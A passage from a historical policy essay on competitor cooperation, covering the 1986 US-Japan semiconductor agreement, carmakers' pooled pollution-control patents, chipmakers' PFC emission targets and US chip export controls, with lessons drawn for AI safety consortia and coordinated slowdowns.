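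Fujimura thinks the technology had become harder to divide into separate problems. In the 1970s, engineers could improve the equipment for drawing circuits without worrying much about the other steps in making a chip. By the 2000s, the choice of material and the design of the transistor depended on each other, so companies could no longer share the basic work without revealing a good deal about their products.

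### Could AI developers share safety research this way?

Some safety research resembles the work that chipmakers were willing to share. Methods for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, are useful to every AI developer and give none of them much advantage in selling its models. Training methods are harder to share. If a technique makes a model both safer and more useful, its inventor has a commercial reason to keep it secret. If a technique works only with a particular model's training, sharing it could also expose the details that developers guard most closely.

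A safety consortium could copy several arrangements that worked for chips. It could charge compulsory dues, so that members could not rely on one another's spending, and set them low enough for small developers to join. Its director could choose which researchers to borrow, as Tarui did. It should probably let members publish or patent their results promptly, since Japanese companies seem to have delayed patents they could not keep.

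Joint safety research would not necessarily slow AI developers down. Neither the VLSI project nor SEMATECH asked its members to limit their own work, and both governments wanted them to move faster. AI developers could spend any money they saved through joint safety research on building more capable models. They might also do less safety research of their own, much as SEMATECH's members seem to have cut back their separate work. This would be harmless if the joint research fully replaced what they had dropped, but a consortium would need to check that it did.

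A safety consortium would also have less reason to exclude foreign companies. SEMATECH kept them out while the American industry was behind, then began working with them in 1995 on equipment for larger silicon wafers. By the early 2000s, 5 of the 13 members of its successor, International SEMATECH, were foreign. American chipmakers could safely wait until they had regained the lead, because a competitor with worse equipment was no danger to them. Waiting would be riskier for AI developers, since a serious accident at a foreign company could harm people everywhere.

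## The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, 1986–1996

In 1986 the United States pressed Japan to accept minimum prices for the memory chips it exported and to steer its companies toward buying more foreign chips. American chipmakers were losing money and market share to Japanese rivals, and SEMATECH would not start until the following year. The agreement stopped the cheap exports, largely because the Japanese government limited its chipmakers' output. American computer makers paid more for memory, Japanese chipmakers earned large profits, and in 1991 the two governments dropped the price rules. They kept a target for foreign chip sales in Japan, which foreign companies reached in late 1992.

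### The 1985 slump

Memory chips are expensive to develop but cheap to make once the factory is running, so when demand falls, companies keep producing and cut prices. In 1985 demand fell just after a burst of investment. American shipments of microcomputers had grown fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then dropped 8 percent. Hart (1987), in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, reports that chipmakers had spent $6 billion on plant and equipment in 1984, and that one research firm estimated world demand in late 1985 at about 40 percent of capacity. The price of a 256K DRAM, the newest common memory chip, fell from $38 in January 1984 to $2.10 two years later.

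American merchant chipmakers, which made chips mainly to sell to others, went from a pretax profit of 14 percent of sales in 1984 to a loss of almost 10 percent in 1985. Intel, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stopped making DRAMs, and another producer, Mostek, went bankrupt. That left two American merchants making DRAMs, Texas Instruments and a small Idaho company called Micron. IBM and AT&T still made DRAMs for their own use.

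Irwin, who worked for the President's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, thinks weak demand caused most of the harm to American chip companies. Japan's share of American DRAM consumption fell from 29 percent in 1983 to under 14 percent in 1985. A federal working group attributed three-quarters of the drop in American chip companies' revenue to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share, and Japanese companies lost money too.

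Import figures understate the pressure from Japan, though, as Irwin acknowledges. DRAMs sell on a world market, so extra Japanese chips sold in Europe or Asia also push down the American price. Some Japanese companies were also clearly willing to pay for market share. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl 1992) describes a memo in which Hitachi told its American salespeople to keep cutting prices by 10 percent until they won certain customers, and guaranteed them a profit.

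### The complaints against Japan

In June 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, petitioned the US government under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The SIA pointed out that American companies had 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in other markets, but only 11 percent in Japan.

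Economists in the Reagan administration doubted that Japan's market was closed. Japan had removed its formal import barriers in 1975, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) could not name a current government policy that kept American chips out. Japan's biggest chipmakers were also its biggest chip users and often supplied themselves, as IBM did. The SIA's figures could have reflected either a closed market or each country's companies doing best at home.

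The SIA never filed a dumping complaint, because members such as IBM bought more chips than they sold and wanted low prices. Individual companies filed their own. Micron filed one about 64K DRAMs in June 1985. In September, Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. In December, the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening a case itself, on DRAMs of 256K and above.

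The department found that Japanese companies were selling 64K DRAMs an average of 21 percent below fair value. Its preliminary figures were 40 percent for the larger DRAMs and up to 188 percent for EPROMs. The department defined fair value as its own estimate of cost plus a profit of at least 8 percent, so these margins did not prove that the companies were selling at a loss. The one company that supplied verifiable profit figures for 64K DRAMs had earned more than 8 percent.

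Japan now faced heavy duties and possible retaliation under section 301. The House of Representatives voted 408–5 in May 1986 to recommend action if talks failed. In June an American negotiator, apparently bluffing, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had already offered to set minimum prices for chips sold in the United States. American chipmakers refused because Japanese companies could still sell cheaply in other countries, which would give American computer makers a reason to move production there. According to Hart, they also argued that minimum prices would violate antitrust law.

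They had some reason to worry. In 1982 a Commerce Department official warned MITI that his department was inclined to monitor Japanese chip prices, and Japanese companies cut their exports. Months later, the Justice Department began investigating whether the companies had colluded to raise American prices. Nothing came of the investigation, but the Justice Department had treated conduct prompted by the Commerce Department as a possible crime. A formal settlement of a dumping case was safer because such settlements can carry implied antitrust immunity.

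### What the two governments agreed

The US and Japanese governments finished negotiating shortly before midnight on July 30, 1986, and signed the five-year agreement on September 2. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the body that then oversaw world trade rules, circulated the public text as *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986). The public text and a secret side letter covered four main subjects.

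- **Minimum prices.** The United States suspended the cases on EPROMs and larger DRAMs. In return, Japanese exporters reported their costs and American sales, and the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each company's chips every quarter. A company with low costs could therefore charge less than its rivals.
- **Japanese monitoring.** Exporters also sent MITI cost and price data on other chips, including microprocessors. If the United States suspected a sale below fair value, it could demand consultations lasting up to 14 days. Japan promised "appropriate actions" to prevent such sales in the American market.
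- **Sales to third countries.** Both governments recognized the need to prevent dumping elsewhere, but Japan promised only to monitor costs and export prices "as appropriate".
- **Sales in Japan.** The public text called for "gradual and steady" improvement in foreign companies' access to the Japanese market. The side letter noted the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of the market within five years, and added that Japan "considers that this can be realized".

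Both governments also said they intended to avoid policies that encouraged "inordinate increases" in production capacity.

The 20 percent figure came from the American industry. Studies for the SIA had estimated that American companies would have 24 to 40 percent of the Japanese market if it were open. Secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it also led to a dispute in which Japan denied having guaranteed anything and the United States held Japan to a promise that Washington could not publish.

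### Why the price floor kept new chips expensive

Chipmakers get better at making a chip as they produce more of it, so its cost falls quickly. The Commerce Department calculated each company's minimum price from its average cost over the reporting period, plus 8 percent profit. Suppose a new chip costs $10 to make and its cost falls 28 percent each time the company's total output doubles.

| Total output so far | Cost per chip | Minimum price |
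|---|---|---|
| Starting level | $10.00 | $10.80 |
| 2 times | $7.20 | $7.78 |
| 4 times | $5.18 | $5.60 |
| 8 times | $3.73 | $4.03 |

Without a minimum price, the company might charge $5 from the beginning, a practice called forward pricing. It would lose $5 on each of the first chips, but the low price would bring in orders, and the extra production would lower its costs sooner. By the time output had grown eightfold, it would make a profit of $1.27 on each chip. Under the agreement, the company had to start at $10.80, so it would sell fewer chips and take longer to reach the lower cost.

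In practice the minimum was often even higher, because the department worked from old production data. A company whose cost had just fallen to $7.20 might still have to charge $10.80. The first minimum prices came out in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had roughly doubled. The department lowered the next quarter's minimums after the SIA brought it better data.

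Forward pricing, or selling chips below their current cost in the expectation that costs will fall, makes commercial sense even for a company that isn't trying to drive out its rivals. But it favors companies that can afford early losses, and Japan's large electronics groups, with their close ties to banks, could do so more easily than American merchant chipmakers. The price floor protected the financially weaker companies from that disadvantage, but their customers had to pay at least the current cost of chips that would soon be much cheaper to make.

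### MITI cuts production

MITI could not easily make companies raise prices, so it tried to get them to cut production. It issued supply and demand forecasts to guide production, and companies that did not cooperate could face delays in getting export licenses. At first many ignored the guidance. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the least cooperative, although its American parent was one of the two merchant producers that the DRAM rules protected.

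Chips stayed cheap in other Asian markets while the American price rose, which made smuggling profitable. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, and with a price difference of around $2 per chip, one trip across the Canadian or Mexican border could save a buyer more than $40,000. American officials also looked for violations. In March 1987, the CIA lured sales agents of Japan's Oki Electric into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

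MITI asked for a 10 percent production cut in early 1987. Bartl cites a report that the actual cut was 32 percent, and Japanese executives later complained of a 50 percent cut. The SIA accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. Irwin finds this criticism baffling, because cutting production was the natural way to raise export prices. Clyde Prestowitz, who had championed the chipmakers inside the Commerce Department, later admitted that the United States had in effect asked Japan for "a government-led cartel".

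### The 1987 tariffs

President Reagan retaliated on April 17, 1987, with tariffs of 100 percent on Japanese computers, televisions and power tools worth $300 million. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's semiconductor market. The foreign share of that market had been 8.5 percent just before the agreement and 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986. It rose to 9 percent in early 1987, but nobody knew that until preparations for the tariffs were well under way. The complaint about market share was premature, since Japan had agreed only to gradual improvement over five years.

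The administration put the tariffs on products that the big Japanese chipmakers sold but that American buyers could mostly get elsewhere. It left out chips, which American computer makers needed. The tariffs still hurt American companies such as IBM and Zenith, which imported some of their own computers. Some Japanese companies avoided the tariffs by removing enough chips from their circuit boards for customs officers to treat the boards as parts. American importers then put the chips back.

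The tariffs got Japanese chipmakers to follow MITI's guidance more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. The administration lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June and another $84 million in November, when it judged that Japan was fully complying with the dumping rules. The remaining $165 million, imposed over market access, stayed in place until 1991.

### Europe's complaint and the GATT ruling

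European electronics companies bought most of their chips from abroad, and they feared that the United States and Japan, which made about 80 percent of the world's supply, had formed a price cartel. The European Community challenged the agreement at GATT in October 1986.

In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's controls on sales to third countries broke the rule against restricting the quantity of exports. MITI's guidance was technically voluntary, but the panel thought companies had strong reasons to obey, because they wanted to avoid more trouble with the United States and sent MITI enough data for it to tell who was not complying. Delays of up to three months in granting export licenses also broke the rule. The panel did not find that the market-access provisions discriminated against Europe. Japan then said it would stop monitoring prices in third countries.

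The ruling shows that a government's unofficial encouragement could count as a government restriction under world trade rules, even though it gives companies no defense under American antitrust law.

The European Community, which was also investigating Japan for dumping, dropped its objection to minimum chip prices and reached its own agreement on them in 1989. The prices were based on average cost plus a 9.5 percent profit margin, slightly higher than the margin in the American formula.

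### Computer makers fight back

Memory chip prices normally fell sharply after a chip's introduction, but in 1988 they rose. Irwin reports that the price of a 256K DRAM went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, while long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed. According to SIA figures cited by Bartl, American computer makers paid $22 for a DRAM during the agreement while their Japanese competitors paid $16. Memory grew to nearly half the cost of a microcomputer. Sun Microsystems had a five-month backlog of orders for one powerful workstation.

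American computer makers had been slow to oppose the agreement. Their main trade association also represented chipmakers, and many members had assumed the dumping penalties were only a bargaining tool. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a separate group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, which charged other companies $50,000 to join. The group told the government that the agreement should not continue.

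The US Trade Representative told the chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences themselves. In October 1990 they proposed ending the minimum prices but keeping the 20 percent market-share target, with an extra year to reach it. The computer makers cared little about the target as long as any penalties against Japan did not hurt them. The two governments largely accepted the plan in a new five-year agreement, signed on June 4, 1991.

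Japanese companies still had to keep records of their costs and prices, but they had to give them to the Commerce Department only if there was a dumping complaint, and then within 14 days. The 20 percent target moved from the secret letter into the public text, which called it "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In exchange, the United States lifted the last of the 1987 sanctions.

### Did Washington organize a Japanese cartel?

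The agreement clearly got the Japanese government to coordinate its chipmakers' output. It is less clear how much of the 1988 price rise this caused. Some shortage was likely even without MITI's intervention, because demand for computers had recovered strongly, AT&T had stopped making DRAMs, a disaster had struck a Hitachi factory, and the industry was switching from 256K to 1-megabit chips.

EPROMs also had minimum prices, but their price did not jump in 1988 as DRAM prices did. This suggests that the minimum prices alone did not cause that jump. Intel, AMD and other American companies had stayed in the EPROM business, and Japanese companies had a much smaller share of it than of DRAMs. Japanese companies' dominance of DRAMs, together with the production cuts, probably mattered more than the minimum prices.

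American DRAM prices also stayed well above the minimum after MITI began to intervene less in 1989. The economist Kenneth Flamm found that before 1986 Japanese chipmakers seem to have managed to restrain output only after officials stepped in. Irwin sees evidence that the trade restrictions then made it easier for the companies to cooperate without an explicit agreement. High prices alone don't prove this, since a shortage of factories could also have caused them.

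Flamm argued that MITI had pressed some companies to invest less in new capacity. Parsons (1999) checked this against company figures in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*. NEC's chip investment fell from 140 billion yen in 1984 to 40 billion in 1986 and 1987, then rose to 90 billion in 1988 and 105 billion in 1989. Hitachi's investment followed a similar pattern. Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, fit Flamm's account better because its investment barely grew relative to its production.

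These figures make a lasting, industry-wide limit on investment unlikely. They do not rule out a limit on DRAMs, because they cover all kinds of chips and memory was only about 30 percent of Japanese production. The low investment of 1986 and 1987 could have caused the shortage of 1988, but the companies had just been through a severe slump and might have invested little anyway. MITI's production cuts probably made the shortage worse, and the evidence for a lasting cartel is suggestive but not conclusive.

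### Who gained and who lost

Japanese chipmakers gained the most from the agreement. By one estimate, they made $1.2 billion in profit on 1-megabit DRAMs in 1988, which they could spend on research and new factories. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) argues that the price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. He adds that because the floor did not apply in Japan, Japanese computer and electronics companies could buy chips for less than their foreign competitors could. He concludes that the floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry.

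Irwin reports a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion. The agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs, so buyers lost more than $500,000 for each one. Another rough estimate was that one job was lost in computer manufacturing for every job saved in DRAMs. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but the United States almost certainly lost more from higher memory prices than its chipmakers gained.

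South Korean companies benefited from the higher prices without having to limit their own output. By the autumn of 1986, Japanese chipmakers were already complaining that the rules gave Korean and European companies an advantage. Irwin thinks high DRAM prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. By the mid-1990s, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. The agreement seems to have sped up the Korean companies' entry rather than caused it, since it does not explain why they wanted to make memory chips or why they became so good at it.

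In 1992 Micron also filed a dumping complaint against South Korean chipmakers. South Korea offered an agreement much like Japan's, including measurable increases in purchases of American chips. Micron opposed it because it expected high duties, and the American government did not take up the offer. Micron was wrong about the duties. Samsung's preliminary dumping margin was 87 percent, but its final margin was less than 1 percent after the Korean companies supplied their cost data.

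### Did the agreement save American chipmakers?

The two American merchants still making DRAMs did well. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But most of the companies that had left the business stayed out, though Motorola returned with technology licensed from Toshiba. Seven companies backed U.S. Memories, a consortium that would have made DRAMs for its members, but it collapsed in January 1990, partly because Apple and Sun would not commit to buying its chips.

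The case that the agreement helped American companies is stronger for EPROMs than for DRAMs. Bartl thinks it revived the EPROM industry and let American companies keep their lead. It came before they had lost the EPROM market, and the threat of duties of up to 188 percent remained in place. Most American DRAM producers had already left the market by 1986.

In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, Irwin (1996) argues that the agreement had little to do with the wider American recovery. In his view, American companies were right to move from memory to microprocessors and specialized chips, which were more profitable and harder to copy. His argument is persuasive for DRAMs, but it gives too little credit to the protection of EPROMs, which Intel and AMD still made.

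There is better evidence that the effort to open Japan's market worked. The foreign share rose from 8.5 percent in 1986 to between 13 and 14 percent in early 1991, then reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992. Hardly anyone had expected it to meet the deadline. MITI had surveyed companies' purchasing plans and urged them to buy more foreign chips, while American companies had expanded their presence in Japan.

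Irwin reports that detailed sales figures largely fail to support the idea that foreign companies gained simply because Japanese customers wanted more microprocessors, an American specialty. Parsons notes that Flamm also found that most of the gain came from selling more within existing types of chips. A weak Japanese economy helped foreign companies too, and their share had slipped to about 18 percent by mid-1993. The target probably increased foreign sales, though not necessarily by the full recorded gain. The second agreement ended in 1996, and chipmakers have since cooperated through an industry body, the World Semiconductor Council.

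### Numbers that officials could check

The 20 percent target gave both governments a figure to check every quarter. Earlier promises to "encourage" purchases had included no such figure, and little had changed after Japan made such a promise in 1983. Company data also made it possible to check prices. Exporters reported 35 types of information, including production costs, shipping and discounts, and MITI promised to protect their business secrets.

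AI developers could similarly report to a government how much computing power they use to train each model. The government would need to prevent developers from seeing one another's reports, which they could use to copy competitors' plans or to collude.

The chip agreement also shows why a numerical target should be defined in advance. The 1986 text included no method for calculating market share. Near the end of the first agreement, the foreign share was about 13 percent by American figures and about 16 percent by Japanese figures. Even in 1985, it would have been nearly 20 percent if the calculation had excluded chips that Japanese companies made for themselves. The governments did not agree on their methods until 1991. A limit on training AI models would also need a careful definition, for example of whether several smaller training runs count as one large one.

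### Restraint that pays

Japanese chipmakers resisted production cuts at first, but the cuts turned out to be very profitable. Antidumping duties would have sent the extra money from higher prices to the US Treasury, but minimum prices let the Japanese companies keep it, even though the policy was supposed to discipline them.

A coordinated slowdown could reward AI developers in a similar way. If they agreed to delay new models, they could spend less on development and might be able to charge more for their existing models. This would give them a reason to keep the agreement, which most plans for a slowdown badly need, but also a reason to prolong the delay after the danger had passed. Customers would have good reason to suspect a cartel. A government could reduce this problem by taxing the extra profits or by setting an end date that the developers could not extend themselves.

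High profits would also attract outsiders, as they attracted South Korean chipmakers. An outsider that caught up could release the kind of model the slowdown was meant to delay.

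## Industry bodies and pollution: carmakers from the 1950s, chipmakers from 1999

Competitors have sometimes cooperated to reduce a harm to the public. This kind of cooperation is closer to AI safety than fixing chip prices or keeping machine tools from the Soviet Union. American carmakers began pooling their research and patents on exhaust pollution in the 1950s, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control equipment. The World Semiconductor Council, which the chip industry formed in 1996 as the trade conflict between the United States and Japan wound down, set a target in 1999 for cutting emissions of some powerful greenhouse gases. Chipmakers in Japan and Europe cut theirs by at least four times as much as the target required.

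### What the carmakers agreed

In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit made artificial smog by shining ultraviolet light on gasoline vapor, nitrogen oxides and ozone in a test chamber. Carmakers denied that cars polluted the air until other scientists accepted his results. The carmakers then handed the problem to the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), whose members made 99 percent of American cars, trucks and buses.

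Much of what is known about the AMA's work comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges. Representative Burton obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memorandum presents the prosecutors' case, which the companies never answered at trial, but it quotes at length from the companies' own letters and minutes.

The members signed a patent agreement in 1955, with four main terms.

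- Each company licensed its pollution-control patents to the others for free.
- If a company bought an outsider's patent for more than $300, the others could use it by sharing the cost.
- If a company agreed to pay an outside inventor a royalty, the others could have the same rate. An inventor who accepted ten cents per device from one company could not get more from the next.
- Outsiders had to let a joint committee examine their ideas. The members removed this rule from the text in 1957 on legal advice, but the AMA went on recommending the practice.

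The aircraft makers had also shared future patents, but they kept improving their airplanes because customers wanted faster ones. Few drivers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker that had to share its pollution controls with every rival had little reason to develop them.

The carmakers also had understandings that went beyond patents. In January 1958 their engineering chiefs voted for a single announcement and a uniform adoption date for any device the industry chose. Companies were not supposed to seek publicity for their own solutions. When Ford promoted an exhaust device in 1957, a Chrysler engineer complained that it had more or less broken a promise. The AMA's patent manager told the grand jury that the common date pressed some companies to move before they felt ready and let others wait.

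### How much did they delay?

About a quarter of a car's pollution came from the crankcase, the casing around the lower part of the engine. In 1959 General Motors (GM) found that a valve already used to keep dirt out of military engines would stop most of these emissions. The patent agreement did not cover this valve, so GM could have used it to get ahead of its rivals. Instead, the members extended the agreement to the valve and fitted it to 1961 models sold in California.

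A Ford manager reported in January 1961 that the company could fit the valve on all its 1962 cars nationwide. Two smaller companies favored doing so, but no company did. That May, Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation, and in December the AMA's board agreed to fit the valve on all 1963 models.

Exhaust controls took longer. Under a 1959 California law, carmakers had to install them within a year of the state certifying two devices. Perhaps as early as 1960, Chrysler had a system of engine adjustments that reduced exhaust pollution. Its smog engineer, Charles Heinen, told a researcher at the chemical company Du Pont that the rest of the industry would have "severely chastised" Chrysler for seeking certification alone. But Los Angeles County wanted cleaner cars for its fleet, and in 1964 Chrysler sold it about 1,000. Ford's president complained that Chrysler was getting the publicity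 and the sales "while giving up nothing".

In March 1964 the AMA announced that its members, including Chrysler, aimed to meet California's exhaust limits with their 1967 models. Ford was privately preparing to meet them a year earlier, but an internal memo recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture". In June California certified four devices made by outside companies, which triggered the law. By August the carmakers had announced that they could equip their 1966 models after all.

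The AMA also kept some findings from regulators. It finished a report on fuel evaporation in September 1961 but did not release it to California until March 1965. A government expert suspected that the companies wanted time to fix their worst models, some of which lost more than twenty times as much fuel to evaporation as others.

The documents in the Congressional Record are strong evidence that the companies coordinated when to introduce pollution controls, which probably delayed the crankcase valve nationally by about a year. It is harder to tell how quickly the companies would have acted on their own. A Ford engineer told an inventor's employee in 1963 that if GM and Chrysler didn't control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive", so competition for ordinary customers gave Ford no reason to act. Yet when Los Angeles County offered to buy cleaner cars, Chrysler supplied them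 and Ford offered its own the next year. The agreement probably did the most damage when a buyer or a regulator gave one company a reason to go first.

### The companies' defense and the settlement

A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. On January 10, 1969, the Justice Department filed a civil suit, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, which also named GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. According to Time, Chrysler replied that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

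The companies set out their defense the next year in General Motors et al.'s *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, after several states tried to sue them in the Supreme Court. They said that California officials had pressed the industry to act, and that the companies began cooperating before any law required pollution controls or any customers demanded them. They said the patent agreement was royalty-free and open to others, and that they had to work together on some problems, such as finding a reliable way to measure exhaust. They also pointed out that they had fitted the crankcase valve in California before the state required it.

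A 1959 American Motors memo gives a less flattering reason for fitting the valve early: announcing it before a state hearing might slow regulation. The companies may have had both motives. Their defense is convincing for shared research and test methods but does not explain why they needed a common installation date.

After eight months of negotiation, the government and the carmakers agreed on a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without a finding of guilt. The judge entered it on October 29, 1969. States and cities objected because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability to support their own claims for damages, but the court refused to let them join the case (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The judge also remarked that the government was relying on a "novel and unadjudicated theory".

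The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later loosened it. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still banned agreements to delay pollution controls but permitted lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators. The carmakers also had to license the patents from their old pool to anyone who asked, generally without royalties. The new decree was to expire after five years.

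The states and cities had less success with their own suits, which sought to make the carmakers pay for fitting pollution controls on cars already on the road. Judge Real (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1973) dismissed these claims in 34 cases because antitrust law protects competition and the harm here was a public nuisance. He considered the patent agreement itself legal, though he noted that the companies had also agreed not to offer new devices without one another's consent. The plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, so he did not have to decide how long the companies had held any device back.

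### The chipmakers' target

Chipmakers use perfluorinated compounds (PFCs) to etch circuits and clean the chambers where they coat silicon wafers. Over a century, these gases warm the planet on average about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and they can last for 2,000 to 50,000 years, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

American chipmakers began a voluntary program with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1996 to cut emissions of perfluorocompounds (PFCs). The EPA credits it with prompting similar programs in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, whose members are the chip industry associations of the United States and those four regions, announced a joint goal of cutting PFC emissions to at least 10 percent below their 1995 level by the end of 2010.

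Korean and Taiwanese companies had used very little of these gases in 1995, so a 1995 baseline would have left them almost no room to grow. The EPA explains that the council therefore gave them later baselines, 1997 for South Korea and the average of 1997 and 1999 for Taiwan. This weakened the target somewhat but gave the newer producers a reason to join.

A 10 percent cut was more ambitious than it sounds because the industry was growing fast. An industry forecast in EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) assumed growth of 16 percent a year. At that rate, emissions would have risen about ninefold between 1995 and 2010, so meeting the target required keeping them roughly 90 percent below the forecast.

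Companies mostly calculated their emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. They started with the amount of each gas they used, then subtracted what the manufacturing process consumed and what abatement equipment destroyed. Suppose a factory uses 100 kilograms of a gas and the process consumes 30. If abatement equipment destroys 90 percent of the remaining 70, the factory emits 7 kilograms. For a gas 10,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide, that counts as 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

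These figures are only as accurate as the assumptions about how much gas the process and the equipment remove. The goal also applied to industry associations, not individual companies, and the council published combined totals, so the public could not tell which companies were cutting emissions and which, if any, were doing little.

### Why emissions fell

JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, reports that Japan's chipmakers cut emissions from the 1995 level by 50.6 percent as of 2010 and 67 percent as of 2014. European companies cut theirs by 41 percent by 2010 and a further 42 percent over the next decade, according to the trade publication Electronic Specifier (2021). These are the industry's own figures, but the reductions are large enough that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

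Some of the cuts probably saved money, since a factory that uses gas more efficiently buys less of it. According to EPA's *Semiconductor Industry*, the partnership looked for technologies that reduced emissions and made production more efficient. The industry made the most progress in chamber cleaning, while the EPA found that cutting emissions from the more delicate etching processes at a reasonable cost still needed considerable work. Years later, in *Etch Abatement Needed at 200mm Fabs to Meet WSC Goals for 2020*, Czerniak was still urging older factories to treat their etching gases, though Czerniak works for Edwards, an equipment supplier with an interest in the matter.

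Savings don't fully explain the cuts, because companies also spent heavily on equipment to destroy the gases, which does nothing to improve a chip. Companies were probably also trying to avoid stricter regulation. The Semiconductor Industry Association described its members' voluntary record in a paper for California's air regulator, and European chipmakers publicized their results in 2021, when the European Union was reviewing its rules on these gases. This suggests that companies thought a good record would help protect them from stricter rules, though it doesn't prove that the threat of regulation caused the cuts.

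The data became harder to interpret after 2010, when the council also began tracking emissions relative to output. One region submitted erroneous figures, and the council announced a slight increase in emissions relative to output when they had fallen by 7.1 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that American companies would switch to EPA reporting rules for 2014, which would probably raise their reported emissions even if nothing changed in their factories. A joint target needs one method of calculation throughout, or at least a way to revise older figures to match a new method.

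### Why the two efforts turned out differently

The carmakers failed even though their pollution could be measured. California had set exhaust limits of 275 parts per million for hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent for carbon monoxide, and engineers could test whether a car met them. The chipmakers' emissions totals were, if anything, harder for outsiders to check.

Cost explains more of the difference. By 1969, each pollution control added as much as $50 to the price of a car and gave the buyer nothing in return, while chipmakers could recover some of their costs by using less gas in production. But the carmakers also used their joint body differently. The chipmakers' council set a minimum cut that any company could exceed, while the carmakers' common adoption date worked more like a maximum, because a company that moved early was going against the group.

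AI developers could repeat the carmakers' mistake without meaning to. If they agree to introduce a new safeguard at the same time, they may all wait until the least prepared company is ready. A joint standard should leave each developer free to adopt stronger safeguards sooner and to advertise them.

The EPA worked with the chipmakers as a partner, while California had to force the carmakers to act. California's most effective step was to certify devices from outside companies. The carmakers used none of these devices, but the certification ended their control over the timetable. The Justice Department's lawyers found no proof that the carmakers had boycotted the devices, because the carmakers' own systems performed at least as well. AI regulators could likewise let independent companies show that a safeguard works before requiring developers to adopt it or an equivalent.

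Outsiders were less of a threat to the chipmakers than they would be to AI developers. Chip production was moving to China, Malaysia and Singapore, none of which had an association among the council's original members, though China's joined later. Outside producers could add to global emissions, but they had little chance of taking customers from the council's members because most buyers didn't know or care how much gas a factory released. An AI developer that ignored a coordinated slowdown, by contrast, could offer a visibly better product.

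Neither industry had to give up its main product improvements to reduce pollution. Carmakers could still sell faster, more comfortable cars, and chipmakers kept fitting more circuits on each chip. The chipmakers' success is therefore some evidence that AI developers would keep commitments to test models or share safety methods, but little evidence that they would keep a promise to stop improving their models. The carmakers' case is also limited as an argument against a slowdown, because they delayed a safeguard while still selling the product that caused the harm, whereas a slowdown would delay the product itself.

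## Organizing AI firms against China, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has tried to stay ahead of China in AI by barring companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers and by helping groups of American companies sell complete AI systems in other countries. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let AI developers cooperate against Chinese companies that copy their models. It would also let developers agree to delay or limit their own AI, so it comes closer than the other measures to providing a legal basis for a coordinated slowdown.

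### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to anyone in China. Earlier rules had blocked sales to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers in China have the same chips, and shell companies passed them on to the military. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then began selling slightly slower chips to Chinese customers. The department decided that these were nearly as good for training AI models and restricted them too in October 2023. By then, Chinese companies had bought many of them. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that remained legal until that month.

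The United States could not enforce the controls on chipmaking machines by itself. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. After a reported three-way deal, the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023. Neither government needed a new law. The Netherlands used a European Union rule that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan added 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade act.

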